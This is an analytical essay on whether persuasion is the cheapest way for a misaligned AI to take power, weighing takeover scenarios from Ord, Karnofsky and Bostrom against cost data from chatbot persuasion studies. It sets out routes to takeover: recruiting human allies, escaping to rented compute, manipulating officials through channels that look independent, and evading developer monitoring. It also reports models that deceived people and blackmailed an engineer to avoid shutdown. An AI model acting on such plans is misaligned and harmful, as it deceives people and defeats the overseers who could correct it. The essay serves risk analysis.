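# Is persuasion the cheapest way for an AI to take power because it needs no physical resources?

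## The claim and the argument behind it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain power over human affairs that people can no longer take back. Researchers usually discuss it together with misalignment, which means that an AI's goals differ from the ones its developers intended. One old objection to such scenarios is that software has no body to act with. The usual reply is that it doesn't need one, because an AI that can talk to people can get them to act for it. Some people draw the stronger conclusion that persuasion is the cheapest way for an AI to take power because it needs no physical resources.

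The conclusion could be false even if the reply is true. An AI might be able to take power through persuasion even though another method would require fewer resources. Successful persuasion might also use a great deal of hardware, money and human labour.

### Persuasion, inducement and coercion

Persuasion means changing what people believe, want or do by communication alone, honest or deceptive, without payment or force. Suppose a technician is told to switch off the server an AI runs on. If the AI convinces the technician that the order is a mistake, and the server stays on, that is persuasion, whether or not the order was a mistake. If the AI pays the technician, or gives them something else, to leave the server on, that is inducement. If it threatens to publish the technician's private messages, that is coercion, which works only if the technician believes the threat.

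All three can arrive as text on a screen, but the briber must first have a thousand dollars and the blackmailer must first have the messages. Recent incidents show how the categories mix with one another and with hacking. In August 2026, as KRDO reported, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that Anthropic's most advanced model had, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people while trying to plant malicious code. This was deceptive persuasion used to support a cyberattack. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Geoffrey Hinton brings up a case of coercion, in which a language model was "deciding to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off".

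Promises are hard to classify. An AI might sincerely tell a possible helper that AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their friends well. This is inducement, since the AI offers a reward, but it gives nothing until after the takeover. The AI needs no resources to make the offer now, and the offer's value to the listener depends on how much they believe it.

### What the authors hold

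In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that an AI would not need robots to seize control. He thinks the idea that it would is a misconception, and he blames Hollywood and the media for it. Without robots, an AI could produce only words, pictures and sounds, which Ord says are exactly what taking control requires. He argues that the most damaging people in history were not the strongest, and that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words to convince millions of others to "win the requisite physical contests". The magazine Nautilus printed the passage as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020).

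The contests in that sentence were still physical, fought by people with weapons that somebody had made. The speaker only avoided having to fight in person. Ord concludes only that an AI needs no robots so long as it can "entice or coerce people to do its physical bidding". He does not say that this is cheap, and "entice or coerce" covers bribes and threats as well as persuasion.

Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made much the same point in May 2023, just after leaving Google. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he told a conference that AIs which cannot pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers", and that anyone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there. Hinton has since tended to apply the idea to attempts to shut AIs down. Hogg (2023),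 in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, reported his prediction that AIs would manipulate people to stop them from switching the machines off. In January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he told the BBC that a superintelligent system could convince the person in charge of shutting it down that doing so was a terrible idea.

Staying switched on is much easier than taking over. An AI can stay on if a few people don't switch it off, but to take over it needs many people to do many things and keep doing them. Hinton himself suggests that after a takeover, AIs may keep us for a while "to keep the power stations running".

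Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, gives the most detailed account of what an AI would do with the people it recruited. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, "defeat" means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and subtle manipulation does not count. Openly hostile AIs would be vulnerable because people could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build robots or drones.

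In Karnofsky's account, one way for AIs to get a headquarters is through human allies, who may not know they are acting for an AI. The AIs recruit them by manipulation, deception, threats or promises, give them valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and acquire property in their own names. The authorities would find the danger hard to spot because everything would belong to humans on paper. The headquarters then grows until the AIs have enough military equipment, enough control over other people's computers, or a powerful enough weapon to overpower everyone else.

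In Karnofsky's argument, persuasion is a way to obtain physical resources. The AI still needs land, servers, factories and arms, and its human allies acquire them on its behalf. Karnofsky doesn't treat persuasion as indispensable, either. He notes in a footnote that an AI could rent computing from a cloud provider by posing as an ordinary customer. He also describes a world where people have kept AI scarce, in which a single rogue system hacks into enough servers to copy itself and then recruits a few people.

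Ord's illustrative scenario follows the same order. The AI gets onto the internet, hides thousands of backup copies, takes over millions of poorly secured computers and uses them to empty bank accounts. It recruits human helpers only after this, through coercion (blackmail), persuasion (propaganda) or inducement (payment with the stolen money). Ord thinks it would then be about as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld. Manipulating world leaders comes later, as one of several possible final steps.

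Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on which Karnofsky draws, lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. The others are intelligence amplification (improving its own mind), strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, says an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, get support and encourage courses of action that it favours. According to the guide, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so the term does not cover persuasion by a weak system.

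In Bostrom's scenario, an AI could persuade people to do physical work for it, but it could equally hack into robots and automated laboratories, or buy what it needs with money made online. One easily persuaded accomplice might be enough to complete the preparations, after which the AI builds its own machinery. Bostrom also mentions an AI that gains power by taking over political processes, but he remarks that this may be needlessly slow compared with using machines that work at molecular speed, so his comparison doesn't favor persuasion.

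Yuval Noah Harari comes nearest to saying that words are enough. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay that first appeared in *The Economist* in 2023, the historian wrote that AI had "hacked the operating system of our civilization", by which he meant language. He argues that institutions consist largely of stories, so a machine that masters language can act directly on law, religion and finance. Human rights, for example, are not in our DNA, and more than 90 per cent of money is only information on computers. Harari also expects AIs to form intimate relationships with millions of people and use them to change opinions. His example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who lost his job after publicly claiming in 2022 that Google's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari says the claim was probably false, but that Lemoine had risked a lucrative job for a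 chatbot. The episode is decent evidence that a machine's words can move someone, but poor evidence about what they can obtain, since LaMDA gained no power.

By 2024, when he published *Nexus*, Harari was describing another mechanism. In Gardels's *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, he says AIs need not start from scratch, because people insert them into existing systems, which they can take over from within. He compares this to the best lawyer in America, who is weaker than any lion in the savannah but more powerful than all the world's lions inside the American legal system. The lawyer's power comes from position, because courts and officials are ready to act on the right document. Similarly, what Harari calls an "AI bureaucrat", giving orders in a bank or an army, may not have to change anyone's mind. Most of this is the use of borrowed resources rather than persuasion. Borrowed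 resources are money, equipment, access or labour that belongs to someone else and that the AI uses without paying for it.

An AI might also use words to resist human control without winning supporters. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a November lecture by Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Christiano said that an AI trying to undermine human control could recruit allies or "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government then moved to shut AI down, the system could spread confusion, so that ordinary people could not tell whether the trouble came from the AI or from officials and companies abusing it. Confusion is presumably easier to produce than loyalty, but it is also less useful. It can delay a shutdown, but it does not give the AI people who will act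 on its behalf, for example by signing a lease.

None of these authors says that persuasion is the cheapest route to a takeover, and they mostly do not rank the routes by cost. Some commentary comes closer. The Stellar Moments summary of Hinton's interview adds a claim of its own, that a sufficiently intelligent system will not need force because it will be more convincing than any human. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes is more restrained. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), she calls manipulation "just one tool an agent might use to accumulate power". She guesses that persuasion on the scale of a whole society would play a significant part in perhaps a quarter of the catastrophes that misaligned AI might cause, though nearly all would involve some deception.

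### The argument in premises

Still, the strong claim is not a straw man. It is what one gets by joining up remarks that are each plausible alone:

1. Words cost an AI almost nothing.
2. Words can move people.
3. People control everything physical.
4. So words can obtain everything physical at almost no cost.
5. Every other route to power needs physical inputs from the start.
6. So persuasion is the cheapest route.

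The argument's main problem is the step to 4. Premise 2 is certainly true if it means that some words persuade some people to do some things. But reaching 4 requires the much stronger claim that, for any physical thing an AI might need, some words would persuade the person in charge of it to hand it over. Nobody has shown that, and the history of ordinary persuasion does not suggest it.

A defender can answer that a superintelligence would find words that no human has found. That may be true, but it assumes that more intelligence brings correspondingly more power over others. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts this assumption. Bostrom likens the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks what follows if it is more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. He points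 out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. One participant in the reading group suggests that humans may have become powerful because they got better at storing and communicating information, rather than because of general intelligence. On that view, a machine that communicates superbly might go far. But passing on useful knowledge to other members of one's species is not much like persuading people to act against their own interests.

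To take power through persuasion, an AI needs words, reach, credibility, time, and people who can act. Each requirement casts doubt on a particular premise of the argument.

Premise 1 gives the cost of writing a message, which is mostly the inference cost, the cost of the computing used when a trained model produces text. Premise 2, however, is about messages that somebody has read. Premise 1 must therefore also account for reach, the number of intended people who receive and notice a message. Reach depends on having a channel, such as a chat service, a social media account or a broadcast, so the argument needs the full cost of getting a message written, delivered and noticed.

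Premise 2 is doubtful because persuasion depends on credibility, the listener's reason to believe the speaker's statements and promises. Barnes argues that our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by being manipulated, so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted party to change how people act in important matters after a short exchange. Long personal contact, like that between friends or partners, does seem to work, and Barnes thinks that AI companions and assistants could supply it on a large scale. If she is right, premise 2 still holds, but the persuasion takes months.

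That makes time a factor, so the phrase "at almost no cost" in step 4 is harder to defend. If a plan takes months or years, people have that long to notice it, and a price in dollars per message doesn't account for this risk.

The need for people who can act weakens premise 3. People collectively control everything physical, but any one of them may control little. The average person who enjoys talking to a chatbot cannot open a weapons store or sign over a power station, and the few who can usually need a colleague's agreement. An AI might therefore persuade a million people and still lack the approval it needs.

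Premise 5 is about the other routes, so none of the five inputs bears on it, but it still looks doubtful. In Ord's scenario and one of Karnofsky's, the AI starts by hacking, which requires a computer and a network connection, as persuasion does.

### Four meanings of "cheap"

When people say that words are nearly free, they normally mean marginal cost, which is the cost of one more message or conversation once everything else is in place. Total cost also includes putting everything else in place, and it can be far higher. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky imagines a human-level system, built around 2036, that takes about 10^30 computing operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. At that rate, the computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for a year each. Persuasive skill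 may need additional money. Barnes, asking whether highly persuasive AI is feasible, allows something like $100 million beyond general progress in the field, which she estimates would pay people $20 an hour to hold 30 million ten-minute chats with the system as training material.

A takeover can also be cheap for the AI because humans pay for the infrastructure. Karnofsky expects humans to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, simply because it is profitable. A misaligned AI in such a world would find the data centres built, the electricity paid for and customers already talking to it. The claim that persuasion "needs no physical resources" is most believable if it loosely means that the AI need not own any. The chips still exist and draw power, and their owners can in principle turn them off. But an AI that preferred hacking would run on the same chips, so this kind of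 cheapness gives AIs an advantage over human conspirators more than it gives persuasion an advantage over other methods.

The fourth meaning is low cost per successful attempt. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. To use invented figures, if a conversation costs one cent and wins an ally one time in a thousand, each ally costs ten dollars on average, which is still very little. But suppose each failed attempt also has a probability *q* of exposing the AI, and exposure does damage valued at *L*. If the AI carries on after being exposed, the average cost of a success rises by *qL*(1 − *p*)/*p*, regardless of *c*. If the AI has to stay hidden, exposure could end the entire project. With *q* at one in ten thousand, the risk of exposure is about 9 per cent before the AI wins its first ally and nearly 50 per cent before it wins its seventh.

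The argument in premises switches between these meanings. Premise 1 is about marginal cost, but step 4 treats it as a claim about total cost, or about the AI's own share of the total. Step 6 ranks ways of taking over, which requires comparing the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. Getting from premise 1 to step 6 therefore requires showing that a lower marginal cost brings a lower cost per success. The sources above, which mostly address the question about robots, do not argue that it does.

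## What it costs to produce persuasive words

The argument starts from the premise that words cost an AI almost nothing, which is close to true of the marginal cost. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used ads on Meta's platforms to recruit people to talk with a chatbot. Inference cost about five cents per conversation, while the advertising cost more than three dollars per person recruited.

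The five-cent conversations were short. In the team's two survey experiments, the chatbot typically wrote five messages per conversation, totalling 258 words in one experiment and 281 in the other. In the first experiment, the conversation raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks. If five-cent conversations work equally well outside a survey, inference would cost about one dollar for each additional supporter who remains after five weeks. A billion such conversations would cost $50 million.

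The price is also falling, though estimates of how fast differ widely. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise work by the research group Epoch AI on the lowest price of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later a newer model matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

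Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token, adjusted for model quality, has fallen much more slowly, by about 40 per cent a year. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Zhu's index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

These results can all be right because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the lowest price at which any model can do a fixed task. Zhu tracks list prices across the whole market, where existing models mostly keep their prices and the improvement comes from better models released at similar prices. Zhu also finds no clear evidence that the price of a completed task has fallen, but says the data cannot test Epoch's result.

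A conversation that cost five cents in May 2025 would cost about a tenth of a cent in December 2026 at Epoch's rate, or about two cents at Zhu's. Epoch's rate is the better guide for an AI that only needs to persuade as well as older models did, and Zhu's for one that always needs a recent model. None of Epoch's five benchmarks measures persuasion, so both figures are rough. But the difference hardly matters to the argument, because even five cents is a very small part of the cost of persuading someone.

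### Who pays for the computing

Five cents rents a few seconds on machines that somebody else has already built. The chips in those machines cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's findings, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

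Customers pay part of the cost of running AI models, and investors cover some of the rest. Nils Lehr objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that if AI companies sell at a loss, part of the fall in prices is a subsidy. Training is an additional cost. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) puts the cost of training GPT-3, a 2020 model, in the millions of dollars.

Words are cheap to produce because people have built an enormous number of machines for producing them, and they are building more. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that, by Epoch's upper estimate, nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models, or roughly one for every four people on Earth.

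An AI that talks to people today also depends on the labour of the many people who keep its machines running. Clark points out in *Import AI 462* that even AIs able to design their own successors would need data centres, with equipment and electricity. Clark discusses an interview with Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR, who calls AI "self-sustaining" once it has factories, mines and robots and can keep growing without human labour. Cotra thinks this could happen within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. Lee suggests that if everyone who worked in the world's chip factories disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories might take decades, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replies that AIs could acquire that knowledge through training or by experimenting.

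Whether the AI has to pay for any of this depends on where it is running. A misaligned chatbot that a company offers to the public could work some persuasion into its ordinary answers at no cost to itself, because it would be using the company's resources. It could do this only for as long as the company kept running it.

An AI that has escaped from its developer's control must find its own computing power. Burtell and Woodside reported in 2023 that anyone could run a freely available model the size of GPT-3 on rented chips for less than $20 an hour. A year of continuous use would cost up to about $175,000, for a model far weaker than today's. A small business could afford this, but an AI with no money would have to earn it, steal it or get someone else to pay. It might persuade a sympathetic person to pay, but it would need a computer to run on while doing so. It therefore cannot get its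 first computer by persuasion after it has left the old one. Either someone must have agreed to help beforehand, or the AI must start by hacking or earning money.

### Machines against skilled persuaders

Producing words cheaply would be of little use to an AI if they were much less persuasive than a skilled person's. Chen and colleagues found their chatbot about as persuasive as campaign videos. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, comparing AI with skilled persuaders who could earn more by persuading well.

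Each participant in Studies 1 to 3 rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a person or an AI, without telling them which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from the participant and a reply to each. The participant then rated the position again. Some participants instead chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, and the researchers measured every persuader's effect against this comparison group.

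The human persuaders in Study 1 came from three groups. The first were ordinary people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The second were selected through a four-round tournament of 1,154 Prolific workers. The third were competitive debaters who had all reached the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters picked the ten policy positions themselves. Study 3 added canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the first group could win prizes of up to £1,000.

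| Human persuaders | Number | Pay per hour | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

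The AI shifted people's views by about 13 points in every comparison. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in Studies 1 and 2, and the best was still 4 points below the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent in the human groups. In a fourth study, AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers did.

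Canvassers and AIs differ much more in cost than in skill. At £140 an hour, 14 minutes of a canvasser's time costs about £33. The AIs in these studies wrote roughly seven times as many words per conversation as Chen and colleagues' chatbot, so at the same price per word, each conversation would cost something like 35 cents. The true cost may be several times higher, since the researchers used some of the best models available, but it would still be a small fraction of the canvasser's wage.

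The contest had limits. The canvassers normally work by talking, and here they had to type. All the persuaders were strangers to the participants, and experienced negotiators or salespeople might have done better. The participants were giving opinions on public policy, which they could change without giving anything up, and most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked again months later. Still, the result is strong evidence that a machine's words can be cheap to produce without being second-rate.

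### Why the AI won

Study 2 tested whether coaching could close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and review their own earlier conversations to see how far each one had shifted the other person and what the AI would have written at any given point. After the coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could easily have been chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

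In Study 1, a debater's average reply had 54 words and took 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers also tested a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds and write about as much as a debater. The models followed length instructions poorly, so the researchers adjusted each model's target daily to correct for this. With these limits, the AI had no lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

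The slowed AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns, against 4.7 for the coached debaters, so it probably wrote somewhat more in total. It still only tied with them, which suggests that it was no more persuasive per word than a well-prepared champion debater.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words worked by carrying extra facts. They used software to pick out every claim that someone could check, and then to check it against the web. The steps of their explanation are:

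1. The AI writes long replies almost instantly, so it can say far more than a person in the same conversation.
2. Much of what it says is factual, because its instructions told it to persuade by giving information. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12.
3. People who receive more claims change their minds more. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.
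4. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

Participants' own ratings were consistent with this. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments' strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. They also found the slowed AI more human, but this evidently did not make up for the lost information.

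The evidence is better for the first step than for the third. The researchers deliberately changed the length and speed of the AI's replies, but they changed both together, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation, and Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether it arises because each fact adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular reader, or because people take many arguments as a sign of a strong case.

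The claims apparently did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. If this holds generally, a dishonest AI does not need to find good evidence, though this may hurt the AI later if someone checks its claims.

Adding more claims also brings diminishing returns. Persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling was associated with roughly the same gain. Going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points. If the pattern continued, gaining another 4 points would take more than 100 claims in total, and very few people would read that many. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that the early words produce much of the effect. Their chatbot wrote less in a whole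 conversation than the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies wrote in one reply, yet in the first experiment it moved people by the equivalent of about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The comparison is rough because the countries, issues and models were different.

An AI can write as many words as it likes, so the constraint soon becomes whether people will read them. In Study 2, an unrestricted AI wrote around 1,900 words per conversation, and its readers had signed up for a study that paid about £12 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues say that 14 minutes of sustained attention would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that logins and identity checks may keep an AI from reaching its intended audience.

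Almost anyone can now buy skilled wording for less than the price of a cup of coffee, though it used to be scarce because it took talent and years of practice. But the AI's lead over the best human persuaders came from saying much more to people willing to read it, which requires a channel that allows long replies. If replies were limited to fifty words, with a wait between them, the same AI would be about as persuasive as a coached debater, but much cheaper.

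## Channels and reach: getting people to listen

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. Experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues measure only the second step, because they pay people to take part. Chen and colleagues point out that almost all research on political persuasion by AI has this gap, although real campaigns spend heavily on adverts, phone banks and door-to-door visits just to get voters' attention.

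Both steps affect the price of persuading someone. Let *k* be the cost of showing one person an invitation to talk, *r* the share of those people who go on to have a conversation, *a* the share of conversations that change a mind, and *w* the cost of the words in one conversation. Each persuaded person then costs, on average,

*k*/(*r* × *a*) + *w*/*a*.

The first term is the cost of delivery and the second is the cost of words. The premise that words cost an AI almost nothing applies only to *w*.

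### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen and colleagues estimated these quantities for American voters, starting with two survey experiments on 10,417 people from Prolific. The first was the experiment on college tuition for illegal immigrants, in which about 5 points of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. Other participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported the policy, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video. The teacher's video was as persuasive as the chatbot, both immediately and five weeks later.

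Three minutes is long for a political advert, so the second experiment used real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model and added two issues: transgender people's use of restrooms and, to include a conservative position, opposition to a $15 minimum wage. The advert did better than the chatbot on restrooms. Across all three issues, the share of people who ended up in favour differed by only a tenth of a percentage point between the two.

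The researchers then tried to recruit people outside the survey to talk to the chatbot. In February 2025 they spent $199.74 on Meta adverts that invited people to have a conversation. The adverts reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything, or one for every 264 accounts. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and five cents in inference. If one conversation in twenty wins a lasting supporter, as the five-week result suggests, each supporter costs $74.

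In March the researchers added an offer of a $1 gift card. The adverts cost $96.35 and the gift cards $168. Of the 248 people who came, 59 per cent said nothing to the chatbot. The other 102 had conversations, which cost $2.64 each. On Prolific, where people expect to do paid tasks, a conversation cost about $2.39.

For comparison, the researchers priced a conventional campaign of unskippable YouTube adverts. Campaign professionals told them that these cost about $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election. The researchers assumed that an advert would win over one viewer in 2,000.

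| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per lasting supporter | Possible audience | Supporters from that audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert, unpaid conversation | $3.68 | $74 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Meta advert with $1 gift card | $2.64 | $53 | 130 million adults | 57,000 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 110,000 users | 5,500 |
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 | 42 million viewers in a month | 21,000 |

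The words account for about 2 per cent of the $2.64 cost of a conversation. If they were free, a supporter would cost $52 instead of $53. The gift card and the Prolific fee pay people to turn up, so they are inducement rather than persuasion. Attracting people with words alone was the most expensive of the three ways to start a conversation.

Making an AI more persuasive would save more money than making its words cheaper to produce, but the saving has a limit. Even if the AI convinced everyone who talked to it, each supporter in the unpaid Meta campaign would still cost $3.68, because the AI would still have to reach 264 accounts for each conversation. If it were no more persuasive than Chen and colleagues' chatbot, but everyone who saw the advert agreed to talk, each supporter would cost about $1.28.

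A defender of the strong claim could fairly reply that a brilliant persuader would also write better invitations, and nobody knows how much better an advert could get. But offering people a dollar raised the share who talked only from about 0.4 to 1.2 per cent. The researchers also suspect that their adverts did better than most would, because a university ran them and people respond more readily to universities.

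### Chatbots against adverts

On Chen and colleagues' figures, the chatbot is cheaper than advertising. That ranking depends on how they treated the two survey results.

The survey had forced people to watch the adverts and told them to pay careful attention, so the researchers expected a smaller effect in real life. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of the survey effect would remain in a YouTube advert. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent. The researchers used the lowest figure, 1 per cent, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For the chatbot, however, they assumed that the full survey effect would remain, and they acknowledge that this may favour the chatbot.

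A view costs $0.05 and the lasting effect in the survey was 0.05, so if a share *f* of that effect survives, a supporter costs 1/*f* dollars. With *f* at 1 per cent, this gives the $100 in the table. At the median expert's 14 per cent, it gives about $7, which makes adverts far cheaper than any of the chatbot methods. The order reverses once slightly more than 2 per cent of the effect survives. It can reverse even at 1 per cent, because according to Google's own data these adverts cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, or between $5 and $16 per supporter.

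There is some reason to treat the two differently, because a person who types replies to a chatbot must be paying some attention, while a person in front of an advert may be looking at something else. But the people who came from Meta took less part in their conversations than the people on Prolific did, so the chatbot probably had less effect on them. The $53 figure also includes people who typed only one message, whereas the typical survey participant typed four. Only 73 of the people who came for the gift card typed at least two messages. Counting only them, a supporter costs about $73.

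On most reasonable assumptions, the adverts are cheaper. An advert is also persuasion, and an AI could write one, so this is not evidence against persuasion in general. But almost the whole price of an advert goes to the owner of the channel. An AI that wanted to change American opinion cheaply in 2025 would have done best to buy advertising time on YouTube, which would have required money and an advertiser's account.

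Money alone would not have been enough for a large campaign of conversations. Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the gift card advert, less than 1 per cent, sent at least two messages. If the same advert reached 130 million American adults, about half of the total, it would produce some 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. This would cost only about $4.2 million at the same prices, but spending more would not help much, because half the country would already have seen the advert and nearly all of them would have ignored it.

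Chen and colleagues conclude that conventional advertising is much easier to scale up, but their figures support this only if adverts keep more than 1 per cent of their effect. At 1 per cent, an advert wins over one viewer in 2,000, nearly the same as the chatbot's one in about 2,300. With the median expert's figure instead, YouTube's 42 million monthly viewers would yield 294,000 supporters rather than 21,000, and the advert would win over about 16 times as many people per person reached as the chatbot.

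### The audience a chatbot already has

All of these sums are for an outsider that has to attract strangers, whereas people come to a popular chatbot of their own accord. OpenAI announced in July that it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December its chatbot, ChatGPT, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The weekly users amount to about one in seven people on Earth.

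If a conversation would happen anyway, the delivery term in the formula is zero. The only remaining cost is inference, about one dollar per lasting supporter, which the company pays. This reply to Chen and colleagues is correct about delivery.

Most people do not open a chatbot to discuss college tuition, so the AI would have to wait for a suitable subject or bring one up itself. With an audience this large, the wait could be short. If one user in a thousand raised a suitable subject in a given week (an invented figure), that would make 1.2 million conversations, more than Chen and colleagues' advert could have produced by reaching half the adults in America.

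The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* applies the same reasoning to people in government, who matter more to a takeover than the average user. It notes that in January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and that many legislative staff use AI assistants to summarise bills and prepare for debates. In the post's main example, an AI wants a politician to believe that a trusted adviser is disloyal. The AI tells the politician this directly. The politician also reads a think-tank report that an AI fabricated, gets partly synthetic emails from constituents, and hears a similar story from a chief of staff. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI picks out the weakest. A single system could therefore reach the same person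 through several channels that look independent, and could block other messages.

This would require some coordination, because a chatbot that talks to a billion people runs as a very large number of separate copies. The copy that helps the chief of staff does not automatically have access to what another copy has told the politician. According to the post, mass persuasion is harder without shared memory, though copies could perhaps coordinate through shared documents. One of the post's proposed safeguards is to avoid giving a government's AI systems a large common memory.

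The more serious weakness is that the company running a chatbot controls its access to users. Everything the chatbot tells them passes through the company's machines, and the company can read the messages, retrain the model or turn the service off. OpenAI and Anthropic already read the messages of customers they suspect of spreading propaganda, ban their accounts and share details with other companies. A misaligned chatbot would be subject to the same monitoring. The forum post suggests that an official who catches the AI in a lie should tell the developer, which could retrain the model, and that this may be easier than convincing colleagues in government.

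This protection depends on someone noticing that the AI is misleading people. The post argues that an AI could often do this by choosing which true facts to emphasise, which is much harder to spot than a false statement. It also argues that further training would probably not fix a model on which earlier training had failed. A company with 100 million paying customers would presumably be slow to withdraw its product on suspicion alone. The owner does control the channel, but may be late to use that control.

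An AI that escapes also cannot take its audience with it. If the model behind ChatGPT copied itself to a rented server, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would keep talking to whatever model OpenAI offered them. A misaligned AI can therefore use the cheapest channel only while its developer can examine it and switch it off. After escaping, it would have to find new listeners, as any stranger would.

### The price of a fake account

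A stranger can start by opening social media accounts. Most platforms try to keep out fake accounts by texting a code to a phone number. Dealers get around this check by selling codes received on "farms" of thousands of SIM cards, the chips that connect a phone to its number.

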